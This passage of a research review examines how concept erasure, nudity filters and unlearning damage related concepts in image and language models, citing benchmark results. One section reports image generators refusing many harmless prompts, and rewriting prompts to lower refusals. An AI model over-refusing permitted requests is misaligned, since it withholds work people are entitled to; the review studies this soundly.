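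Erasing a broad category worked especially badly. In nine of the 11 categories, recognition of specific members and their variants stayed at roughly 75% to 97% after the category's name was erased. For example, a model could still draw a bicycle after "vehicle" was erased. Developers who want to block a whole subject may therefore need to list its members as targets, and each added target has its own related concepts that could be damaged.

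The last column of the table shows how often a model gave an attribute to the wrong object. Saha and colleagues wrote prompts that name an erased object with an attribute and a kept object without one, such as a wooden bench and a bird. In some pictures the bench disappeared and the bird was made of wood. The original model made this kind of error 35% of the time. After erasure, the rate was between 52% and 61%.

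Maps of the model's cross-attention suggest how this happens. The word "wooden" acts mainly on the bench area of the picture in the original model, but on the bird in the altered one. A detector that checks only for a bird would miss the mistake. This test covers only prompts that mention the target, so it provides little evidence about users who never ask for it.

### Why UCE looks worse in SEE

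When UCE was used to erase a concept, scores for similar-looking concepts in EraseBench fell from 85.0% to 82.7%, while scores for the concepts the model was supposed to keep in SEE fell from 92.2% to 66.9%. The larger drop in SEE is especially surprising because most of the concepts to be kept are not close to the target. When the target is "cup", for example, they include giraffes and traffic lights.

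Differences in the strength of the edits may be part of the explanation. UCE left cups recognizable in about 10% of pictures in SEE's example, but it left cats recognizable in 47% in EraseBench. If the edits in SEE were generally stronger, they would probably do more damage to other concepts.

SEE's prompts are also more demanding than EraseBench's. The concept to detect can be a whole phrase, such as "small red metallic toaster", so a toaster in the wrong color can count as a failure even if the model can still generate toasters. EraseBench tests only whether the animal or object is recognizable, and many of its prompts are as simple as "A tiger."

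Shared words could matter too. Some of SEE's targets include an attribute, such as a color or size. After erasing "blue couch", all the methods shown failed to draw a blue chair, and after erasing "green broccoli", they failed to draw a green handbag. Erasing the whole phrase may well damage the color along with the object. But this cannot explain every failure, since erasing "large bed" also caused trouble with a red clock.

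The three explanations are guesses based on how the two tests were designed. Running the same UCE-edited models on both sets of prompts would separate the effect of the edit from the effect of the prompts. For now, 67% is a poor estimate of how often UCE preserves an ordinary object in a simple prompt, and 83% is too optimistic for detailed prompts.

### What happens to Mickey when a model loses Snoopy?

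Cartoon characters are a common test because copyright holders might want a developer to remove one character and leave the rest. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) erased Snoopy and tested the effect on Mickey, SpongeBob and Pikachu, the characters closest to him in CLIP's text space. They also tested dogs, as Snoopy's parent category, and legislators, as an unrelated concept.

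For each concept, they generated ten pictures from each of 80 prompt templates. They then calculated FID between the original model's pictures and the altered model's. Unlike the general FID discussed earlier, this score compares pictures of Mickey only with other pictures of Mickey.

After ESD erased Snoopy, this distance was 129 for Mickey, 114 for SpongeBob, 72 for Pikachu, 55 for legislators and 46 for dogs. FID on everyday captions barely changed, from 13.24 to 13.68. Lyu and colleagues' method, SPM, produced much smaller distances: 28 for Mickey, 31 for SpongeBob and 10 for dogs.

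SPM also removed less of Snoopy than ESD did. CLIP classified pictures meant to show Snoopy as a substitute concept 78% of the time for ESD and 20% for SPM. But weak removal cannot explain all of SPM's success, because Concept Ablation, which trains a model to draw a substitute instead of the target, scored only 5.5% on this measure and still changed Mickey about four times as much as SPM did.

Damage increased as Lyu and colleagues erased more targets. With ESD, the FID for Pikachu rose from 72 to 114 when they also erased Mickey, and to 137 when they added SpongeBob. With SPM, the FID for dogs rose from 10 to 13 and then 15.

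*SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the same base model and added Hello Kitty. Its method, also called SPEED, restricts the edit to directions that should leave a chosen set of concepts unchanged. After Snoopy was erased, Mickey's FID was 23 with SPEED, 25 with UCE, 27 with RECE and 106 with MACE. RECE reduced the match between Snoopy prompts and their pictures more than MACE did, but had only about a quarter of MACE's effect on Mickey.

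Li and colleagues report a Mickey FID of 37 for Concept Ablation, while Lyu and colleagues report 111. The name of the method, the base model and the character are the same, so the difference must come from settings or from how the teams generated and scored the pictures. These FIDs are useful for comparing methods within a paper, but not across papers.

SPM's ranking also depends on the test. *DuMo* (2025), another paper on concept erasure, scored the same characters with LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look. SPM preserved the other characters best in that test, although *DuMo*'s own method removed Snoopy more thoroughly. In SEE, however, SPM came last for both removal and preservation.

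One reason may be how SPM sets the strength of a module. It uses the similarity between the prompt and the target, or the share of the target's words that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. If the target is "blue couch", a prompt for a blue chair contains half the target's words, so the module would act at half strength or more. "Snoopy" and "Mickey" share no words, so word overlap would not increase the module's strength. If this is right, SPM suits distinctive names better than phrases built from common words.

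### Other painters and famous faces

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on painters. When they erased Van Gogh, Caravaggio's pictures changed the most with four of the five methods, and Gauguin's changed the least with four. At first sight, this contradicts the idea that close neighbors are damaged most, because Gauguin and Van Gogh were friends who painted together, while Caravaggio worked almost three centuries earlier.

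But the Caravaggio pictures also changed the most, with all five methods, when the target was Picasso or Monet. This suggests that the cause is in the pictures themselves. They may vary more from one to the next, which would raise their FID after any change to the model. A useful baseline would be the FID between two batches of Caravaggio pictures made by the unaltered model with different seeds. EraseBench avoids this problem by comparing recognition rates before and after erasure.

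The Van Gogh test also gives only weak evidence of removal. The score for how well pictures matched Van Gogh prompts fell from 28.75 to only 28.10 with UCE and 26.29 with SPEED. This score is crude and may miss a visible change in style, and Li and colleagues argue that their removal was sufficient. Still, UCE's smaller effect on other painters is not very impressive if it hardly changed Van Gogh.

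Faces are easier to score, because a celebrity detector can check directly whether the picture shows the right person. Li and colleagues erased 10, 50 or 100 celebrities at once, then tested whether the models could still depict 100 others. The last two columns of the table are for the models with 100 celebrities erased, and the final column shows how well their images match everyday captions.

| Method | Kept faces, 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased | Erased faces still recognized | Caption match |
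|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 26.5 |
| SPEED | 89.1% | 88.5% | 85.5% | 5.9% | 26.2 |
| MACE | 87.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% | 4.8% | 24.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 77.9% | 75.4% | 58.8% | 42.9% | 14.9 |
| RECE | 67.4% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 12.1 |
| UCE | 71.2% | 31.9% | 20.9% | 0.0% | 13.5 |

MACE did worst with Mickey but is among the best here, while UCE did the reverse. In Moon and colleagues' test, which erased celebrities one at a time, UCE preserved neighbors better than MACE. So the number of targets seems to matter a great deal, and rankings from single-target tests may not hold for a company that wants to erase many targets.

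Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason for UCE's collapse. UCE minimizes the sum of two squared errors, one for incomplete removal and one for changes to kept concepts. The edit with the lowest total usually leaves some error on the kept concepts, and this error builds up as the list of targets grows.

The caption column shows that UCE's collapse extended beyond faces. With 50 names erased, its match with everyday captions had already fallen to 13.5, about half its original value. At that point the model had trouble drawing almost anything, so its failure with other celebrities is weak evidence about whether similarity to the erased names matters. MACE provides better evidence. With 100 names erased, its score on kept faces fell by 9 points while its caption match fell only from 26.5 to 24.8, so some of the loss on faces may be specific to them.

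### Identity, style and quality

These tests measure different kinds of damage, and a method can cause one without the others. A celebrity detector checks identity, so it can reject a sharp, attractive portrait that no longer resembles the right person and accept a recognizable face with a badly drawn hand beside it. An artifact score rates the first image well and the second poorly.

Sample pictures show all of these failures, but they can give a misleading idea of how common each is. Amara and colleagues use the ibex as an example of a concept that vanishes completely when Receler or MACE erases "goat". In their accuracy table, however, Receler's recognition rate for ibexes was 45%, almost the same as the original model's 46%, while MACE's was 33%. The ibex was also a poor test case, since the original model failed on more than half of the prompts.

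An imitation of a painter's work can be a good picture and still count as damaged if it loses the painter's style. After Kandinsky was erased, the model's imitations of Malevich lost their geometric character. Its imitations of Pissarro lost much of what makes him recognizable after Monet was erased. Amara and colleagues did not apply the artifact score to paintings because the scoring model was not trained to judge artistic style, so their figures for painters cover loss of style but not loss of quality.

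FID between pictures generated before and after suppression combines all these changes with harmless ones. Li and colleagues point to details such as Mickey's hat and the number of his buttons. An extra button may be a mistake or another reasonable way to draw Mickey, and the score does not distinguish between them. Lyu and colleagues call unplanned changes "alteration" and actual forgetting "erosion", but a single FID score does not show how much of each has occurred.

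### Do the results hold for newer models?

The main results in EraseBench, SEE and both character tests come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Saha and colleagues repeated SEE with four methods on versions 1.5 and 2.1 and found almost the same damage. With UCE, for example, recognition of kept concepts was 66.9% on version 1.4, 67.3% on 1.5 and 67.6% on 2.1. So the damage is not specific to one set of weights, but the three models have very similar designs.

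Lyu and colleagues also ran their test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and on SDXL, a larger related model. Li and colleagues tried SPEED on SDXL and on Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the older denoising network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. For both SPEED experiments they give example pictures, which show that the method can work on these models but not how often it damages related concepts.

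Flux, an open image model from Black Forest Labs, differs more. It has a transformer and an additional text encoder. It also uses flow matching, so the network predicts the direction in which to move the unfinished picture rather than predicting the noise in it. According to *FlowErase-RL* (2026), erasure techniques for Stable Diffusion do not transfer to Flux. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) excluded ESD from its Flux experiments because ESD works on predicted noise.

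That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, because at least some old methods can be made to work on Flux, though they may need changes. In the same paper, UCE suppressed most of its targets, although churches and gas pumps sometimes remained. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) also reports results for ESD on Flux, presumably after adapting it.

Much less is known about how erasure affects similar concepts in Flux. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports that its method removes several concepts and preserves general image quality, but the Stable Diffusion results show that general quality scores can miss a lot of damage. *Differential Vector Erasure* comes closer to a useful test. It erases three objects at a time with four methods and scores each method on how well it retains other concepts. When the three objects were parachutes, bananas and Siamese cats, the scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.78.

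All four methods started from the same model, so at least the lower-scoring ones must have damaged it considerably. Collateral damage is therefore not limited to the older design. But a single retention score cannot show whether the damage was concentrated near the targets. Testing that would require running Flux on prompts like those in EraseBench or SEE and comparing related with unrelated concepts.

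## What does suppressing nudity do to bodies, medical images and art?

A researcher who erases "goat" from a model can check how it now draws sheep, but the concepts related to nudity are harder to list. They include bare feet, swimmers, breastfeeding mothers, anatomical drawings and marble statues. Researchers often try to erase nudity but have rarely tested the effect on these related concepts directly. Most of the evidence comes from counts of exposed body parts, companies' accounts of their data filters, and tests of classifiers on paintings. Suppressing nudity clearly also removes many harmless pictures of people. There is much less evidence on whether a model can still draw the remaining bodies correctly.

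### Which body parts disappear?

Chen and colleagues applied 13 suppression methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used NudeNet, a program that finds exposed body parts in pictures, to count what each method had removed:

removal rate = (exposures before − exposures after) / exposures before

They subtracted the removal rate for feet, armpits and bellies from the rate for breasts, genitals and buttocks, and called the result the Genital Ratio Difference (GRD). If a method removes 80% of the sexual body parts and 70% of the others, its GRD is 10 points. A GRD of zero means the method suppresses both groups equally.

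Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength had the highest GRD, 12.0 points. One version of ESD scored 10.3 and AdvUnlearn scored 10.1. Eight methods scored between 3 and 9 points, including UCE (3.4) and MACE (3.5). Another version of ESD scored −0.3. SalUn scored −6.4, which means it suppressed feet, armpits and bellies more than the parts it was meant to remove.

A method can have a high GRD and still cause a lot of collateral damage. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on blocking unsafe images, reports how many exposed body parts remained after several of the same methods were applied. The table shows Chen and colleagues' GRD, then removal rates calculated from those counts.

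| Method | GRD | Breasts, genitals, buttocks removed | Feet, armpits, bellies removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 12.0 | 41.0% | 32.3% | 8.7 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 6.0 | 79.5% | 57.7% | 21.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 10.1 | 95.1% | 84.6% | 10.5 |
| UCE | 3.4 | 79.5% | 80.0% | −0.5 |
| ESD (second version) | −0.3 | 45.1% | 44.6% | 0.5 |

AdvUnlearn has one of the best GRDs, yet it removed 85% of the exposed feet, armpits and bellies. The two sets of results agree closely on AdvUnlearn and ESD, but not on Safe Latent Diffusion. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger guidance affects more of the rest of the body, because the GRD falls from 12.0 at medium strength to 3.8 at the maximum. In the counts from *AEGIS*, however, the difference grows between medium and strong. The conclusion may therefore depend on the prompts, though the counts are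 small, with only 80 exposures left at the strong setting.

### Why did SalUn affect the whole body?

SalUn uses unsafe pictures to find the weights most involved in drawing them, then retrains those weights to produce safe pictures. Chen and colleagues think this teaches the model to associate the entire human body with nudity. Methods that train on safe pictures mainly change how the model interprets words, so they consider these methods less likely to have this side effect.

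Training on unsafe pictures cannot be the whole explanation, because MACE also uses them and has a positive GRD. One difference is that MACE uses masks to locate the target within each picture. That may stop it from treating the whole body as the target, although the experiment did not test this.

The version of ESD that scored 10.3 on GRD trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image. The version that scored −0.3 trains the other layers, which help draw bodies whatever the prompt says. But the second version also removed more nudity, eliminating 64% to 72% of nude images on one standard set of prompts, compared with 42% to 48% for the first. The difference in GRD may therefore partly reflect the strength of the edit.

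### What the GRD misses

The GRD penalizes a method for putting clothes on people. Suppose the original model draws 100 naked people, and after suppression it draws the same people in shirts and trousers. The clothes cover their bellies as well as their breasts and genitals, so the method's score gets worse even if every body is drawn perfectly. A method that draws people with three arms could still score well if it leaves their feet, armpits and bellies bare.

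The detector also makes mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' tests, NudeNet agreed with human labels for nudity on 81.8% of pictures.

Other papers count the loss of a bare belly as a success. *AEGIS* and *Beyond Text Prompts* both classify exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity. These three kinds made up 130 of the 252 "violations" that *AEGIS* counted in the original model's pictures, so a method could lower its nudity count by more than half without removing any exposed breasts or genitals.

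The version of ESD with the negative GRD had the best FID on everyday captions of all 13 methods, although for that test Chen and colleagues had also used it to suppress violence and horror. FID measures general image quality and can't replace a test on bodies, because it can easily miss damage limited to a few subjects, as the earlier examples showed.

### Why nudity is harder to isolate than a painter

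Lee and colleagues tested Diff-QuickFix, a closed-form edit to the first block of the text encoder. It erased painting styles and objects while preserving others well. When they used it against nudity, the share of nude images fell from 24.8% to 7.1%, but the score for how well images matched everyday captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273.

They suggest that nudity is more abstract than a style or an object because it depends on a combination of cues, such as posture and the amount of visible skin. Images of dancers and swimmers contain many of the same cues, so an edit that suppresses the cues could easily affect those images too.

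Nudity also has no obvious substitute, whereas a developer can train a model to treat "Van Gogh" as "painting". Lee and colleagues therefore compare the text encoder's vectors for pairs of prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment". They subtract the difference from the vectors for nudity-related prompts and train the encoder to produce the result. In principle, this removes the nudity without removing the woman.

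It worked slightly better than training towards random directions. The share of nude images on a standard test was 0.66%, compared with 0.96%, and FID on everyday captions was 6.75, compared with 8.05. But neither metric measures whether the model still draws the woman's body correctly.

### How data filters remove women

Filtering the training data can cause a different kind of damage, because the model is never trained on the pictures that the filter removes by mistake. OpenAI described this problem in its account of DALL·E 2, its 2022 image model. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual pictures and set them to catch as many as possible, accepting many false alarms. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of those pictures did not violate OpenAI's policy.

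To see the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of the earlier model GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When asked for "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced mentions of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%.

OpenAI gives two possible reasons. The original data may have contained more sexualized pictures of women than of men, and the classifiers may have been biased against women. Either would lead the filters to remove more pictures of women.

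The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. It trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the full or the filtered data, and used the answer to set the weight:

weight = probability of full data / probability of filtered data

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that a picture came from the full data, the picture's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so it counts four times as much in training as a picture with a weight of 1. OpenAI chose a simple classifier so that it would recognize broad categories, such as pictures of women, rather than learn exactly what the filters had removed.

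After reweighting, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. The filtered model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples OpenAI had checked. But reweighting cannot bring back the missing pictures. If a filter has removed most photographs of breastfeeding, giving more weight to portraits of women in offices will restore how often women appear in the training data but won't help the model learn what breastfeeding looks like.

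According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures for its next model and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualization. This increased the training data and reduced the bias against drawing women, although the system card gives no figure for the reduction.

According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the adult-content filter used for Stable Diffusion 2.0 drastically reduced the number of people in the training data, so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. For version 2.1, the company loosened the filter to reduce false alarms and trained the model further, and it reports that anatomy and hands improved. The improvement is consistent with damage from the first filter, but the extra data and training could also have helped.

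It is unclear how much protection the looser filter still gave. Chen and colleagues found that version 2.1 produced only about 4% fewer nude images than version 1.4 across four sets of prompts. In *AEGIS*, the number of exposed body parts was 60% lower.

### Did filtering cause Stable Diffusion 3's malformed bodies?

On June 12, 2024, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users soon began posting pictures of people with mangled hands and twisted bodies, often generated from ordinary prompts. PetaPixel's *Stable Diffusion 3 AI Makes Eldritch Body Horror Abominations* shows failed pictures of a person napping in a living room and a woman lying on a beach. One user reported getting about one decent image in 20 attempts.

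Some users blamed the removal of adult pictures from the training data. 404 Media could not confirm this in *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*, and Stability AI did not respond to its questions. But Stability AI's research paper on the model says the company filtered out sexually explicit images. Justin Maier, head of the model-sharing site Civitai, had made a similar complaint about an earlier model, SDXL. He argued that a model that does not learn to draw genitals properly also draws other body parts worse, even fingers.

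This is plausible, because nude pictures show how limbs join the body without clothing in the way, and an overly broad filter might also remove clothed people lying on beds or beaches. But the cause of the malformed bodies is still unknown. Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture, and nobody seems to have published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. Stability AI conceded in *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5* that the June release had not fully met its standards. It did not mention filtering, but described changes to the architecture and training of the new Medium model.

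The closest thing to a controlled test of filtering came two years later. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same image model on collections with different proportions of unsafe pictures. Their original collection had 7.94 million images, of which a classifier flagged 96,000 (1.2%) as unsafe. Removing those had almost no effect on general quality:

| Measure | Unfiltered | Filtered |
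|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 27.9 | 28.1 |
| CLIPScore (higher is better) | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| ImageReward (higher is better) | −1.19 | −1.23 |

ImageReward is a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The differences in FID and CLIPScore are small compared with the variation among the seven models in the main experiment. The drop in ImageReward is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of those models, but that gap is only about 0.04. Filtering also lowered the share of unsafe pictures from 20.6% to 16.6%, on a test where nine out of ten prompts were written to elicit them. Sexual content and nudity depended more strongly than other categories on the proportion of unsafe training images.

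These results make it unlikely that any filtering of sexual images ruins an image model, but they do not rule out damage to anatomy or art, because the quality scores came from everyday captions.

The filter also removed few images. Nudity accounted for about 28% of the flagged pictures, so removing it took out roughly one training image in 300, compared with one in 20 for OpenAI's DALL·E 2 filters. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model with a much stricter filter, which discarded another 14.7% of the images, but they did not include that model in their main quality comparison.

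Most of their training pictures also came from other image models, Flux and Midjourney, so the experiment cannot show what a model loses when a filter removes photographs of real bodies. They trained one filtered model on 1.5 million real images, but used it to measure how often unsafe pictures still appeared.

### Classifiers that mistake art for pornography

Classifiers that check finished pictures can block harmless ones, including art. In 2024, Riccio et al. tested three public nudity classifiers (NudeNet, Yahoo's OpenNSFW2, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble) on artworks and pornography. The artworks included 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored and 3,173 nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection. The table shows how many pictures each classifier marked as unsafe.

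| Classifier | Censored contemporary art | WikiArt nudes | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

The study included the contemporary works because platforms had rejected them, so the WikiArt figures are a better guide to art in general. Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was probably more permissive rather than better at recognizing art. NudeNet did about as well on the WikiArt nudes and caught far more pornography.

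The classifiers rejected some kinds of art more often than others. NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes in WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones, and Private Detector had a similar gap. All three classifiers flagged the same 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

Riccio et al. then trained the classifiers further on WikiArt nudes and pornography. Accuracy rose above 95% on new pictures from those two sources. But all three classifiers still flagged about 40% of the contemporary works, and Private Detector did much worse on them than it had before this training. Two thirds of those works were photographs or photorealistic drawings, so the classifiers may have learned to distinguish paintings from photographs rather than art from pornography.

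A CLIP-based classifier did better by comparing each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Sexually Explicit Nudity". It flagged 15.3% of the contemporary works and only 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, but it missed 17.2% of the pornography. These classifiers are now old, and no later study seems to have repeated the comparison with newer ones.

Better training data can help a classifier raise fewer false alarms without missing much more, as OpenAI found with DALL·E 3. An early version of its classifier for finished pictures wrongly flagged 22.3% of the acceptable images in one test. This was partly because OpenAI had labeled the training pictures by their prompts, and a suspicious prompt can produce a harmless picture. After OpenAI corrected many of the labels and made other improvements, the rate fell to 10.4%, while the share of sexual images it caught hardly changed (88.9% before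 and 88.1% after).

### How often do image generators refuse harmless requests?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, measured refusals in complete image-generation products. They had a language model write prompts that sound risky but are harmless, and made a harmful counterpart for each. People checked a sample and agreed that at least 92% of the supposedly harmless prompts in each category were harmless. These are the refusal rates for prompts about sexual content:

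| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 62.0% | 99.5% |
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 34.0% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% |

Across all nine categories, Cheng and colleagues found that systems that were better at avoiding harmful content also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. The trade-off is not fixed, though. For sexual content, four of the five systems refused nearly all the harmful prompts, but Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless ones as DALL·E 3 did. Cheng and colleagues credit DALL·E 3's relatively low rate of mistaken refusals to a language model that checks requests, whereas FLUX1.1 Pro relies on a program that checks the finished picture. Harder harmful prompts might still reveal differences among the four.

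Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users meet a refusal. OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3.

They also tried using a language model to rewrite the harmless prompts before sending them to the image generator. For sexual content, this lowered the refusal rate from 68.0% to 50.5% for Imagen 3 and from 36.5% to 7.0% for DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. But only 66.2% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so users may get a different picture from the one they wanted.

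### Medical images, breastfeeding and sculpture

No published study seems to have compared how well a model draws medical anatomy, breastfeeding, sculpture and painted nudes before and after nudity is erased. *AEGIS* tests "hard negative" prompts for nudity, which usually means harmless prompts that resemble forbidden ones. Amara and colleagues list the Venus de Milo as a concept related to nudity, but their main comparison covers the erasure of other concepts.

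A company's rules may affect medical images more than accidental damage does. When an early version of DALL·E 3 produced nudity in a medical context, OpenAI classed it as a harmful output and used such examples to improve the system. Under that policy, a model that could no longer produce a medical illustration with exposed breasts would count as successfully suppressed.

A useful test would avoid this disagreement by including a version of each subject that requires nudity and one that doesn't. For example, it could pair a diagram of a breast examination with a diagram of the heart, a mother feeding her baby with her breast exposed with a mother feeding her baby under a shawl, and a nude statue with a statue in a robe. Models should still be able to produce the versions without nudity under every policy, while each developer could decide whether losing the others was a failure. The test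 should also include swimmers, people lying down and an unrelated subject such as houses.

The researchers would use the same prompts and seeds before and after suppression, and compare methods that remove about the same amount of unwanted nudity. Doctors could check the anatomy, and art historians could judge whether a painting still had the right style. The researchers would need to record separately whether the subject was missing, covered up, badly drawn or blocked by a filter. With 200 pictures of each subject from each model, the test would usually detect a drop in correct pictures from 90% to 80%.

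Testing a data filter would require training two models on real photographs. The first model's training set would exclude pictures flagged as sexual, and the second's would exclude the same number of pictures chosen at random. If only the first model struggled to draw people lying down, that would be good evidence that the filter was responsible.

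## What do language models lose near the subject they are made to avoid?

A language model can fail a harmless question near the target because it has lost the knowledge it needs, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Unlearning usually damages some knowledge of related concepts along with the target. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so its collateral damage is mostly harmless questions that the model declines to answer.

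### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

In ordinary training, a program shows the model a text and changes the weights so that each next token becomes more probable. Gradient ascent does the reverse with the forget set. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed this method for making a model forget private text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write the quantity that training minimizes as

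gradient ascent loss = average over the forget set of log p

where p is the probability that the model gives to the unwanted answer. The trouble is that a logarithm has no lower limit. Cutting p from 10% to 1% lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by another 2.3. The updates therefore stay large after the model has stopped giving the answer, and they keep changing weights that the model needs for other things. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove facts about invented authors, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

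Their own method, negative preference optimization (NPO), changes the loss so that it levels off:

NPO loss = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p₀ is the probability that the original model gave to the answer, and β is a setting the developer chooses. In effect, NPO multiplies each gradient ascent update by a weight:

weight = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable, so training almost stops on facts the model no longer gives. As β approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

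Neither loss preserves the model's other knowledge, so developers often add a second term that rewards correct predictions on a retain set. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the invented authors, NPO with this extra term was the only method they tested that both produced meaningful forgetting and kept most of the model's other abilities.

RMU, the method that pushes activations in a random direction, comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It ignores the model's answers and works on the activations in one middle layer. The developer first picks a random direction u, of length 1, and keeps it fixed. Training then minimizes two errors at once:

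forget loss = average over tokens of forget text of ‖h − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over tokens of retain text of ‖h − h₀‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

In these formulas, h is the activation vector in the changed model and h₀ is the vector in the original model. c sets how long the new vectors should be, and α sets how much the retain text counts. The first term makes the model's activations on dangerous text large and meaningless, so later layers have trouble using them. The second term keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

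Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia articles as the retain text. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because the model could relearn the unwanted knowledge from similar text. As a result, the training included few examples that would help the model distinguish dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

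### Virology, computer security and law

Li and colleagues' WMDP benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They used RMU to remove the biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. Its accuracy fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell by only one point.

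Scores on individual MMLU subjects look much worse. The table also includes a larger model, Yi-34B, modified with CUT, an earlier form of the method.

| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B, RMU | Yi-34B, CUT |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% → 25.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |
| Computer security | 65% → 45% | 84% → 46% |
| College biology | 68.1% → 63.2% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| All subjects | 58.1% → 57.1% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

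After RMU, Zephyr did barely better than random guessing on virology. Its college biology score fell by only five points, and some of that drop may be chance, since the test has only about 150 questions. Li and colleagues treat the losses in virology and computer security as a fault, because the MMLU questions are introductory and they had wanted to remove only more advanced and dangerous material.

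The researchers also tried removing knowledge of harmless school subjects from Zephyr, which is a cleaner test because nobody has to decide what counts as dangerous. For each subject, they measured how well the model still knew a closely related one that it should have kept.

| Removed subject | Accuracy on it | Related subject | Accuracy on it | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
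| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |

The model's score fell by more points in jurisprudence than in law, the subject Li and colleagues were trying to remove. If ability is measured as the score above the 25% that guessing would give, the model lost about three quarters of its ability in jurisprudence and a fifth in econometrics. It lost more than half in mathematics, but the original model was so weak at mathematics that this figure means little. The method and the model were the same in all three cases, so the damage depends heavily on the pair of subjects. It is debatable whether a model without law should be expected to keep jurisprudence, so econometrics is a clearer example of something a developer would want to keep.

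### Stephen King and *The Shining*

Facts about a person are easier to separate than facts about a whole subject, which has blurred edges. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) targets 200 famous people, including the novelist Stephen King. A model made to forget King should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. To find such neighboring facts, the researchers followed the links on each person's Wikipedia page and selected well-known entries. They produced 11,379 neighbor questions, some written as ordinary questions and others as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

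Jin and colleagues made Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, forget 100 of these people, one at a time. The first two columns of the table show how much of the correct wording the model's answers contained, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Target | Neighbors | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6 | 90.7 | 65.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 64.9% |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 64.8% |
| DPO | 41.9 | 55.2 | 64.1% |

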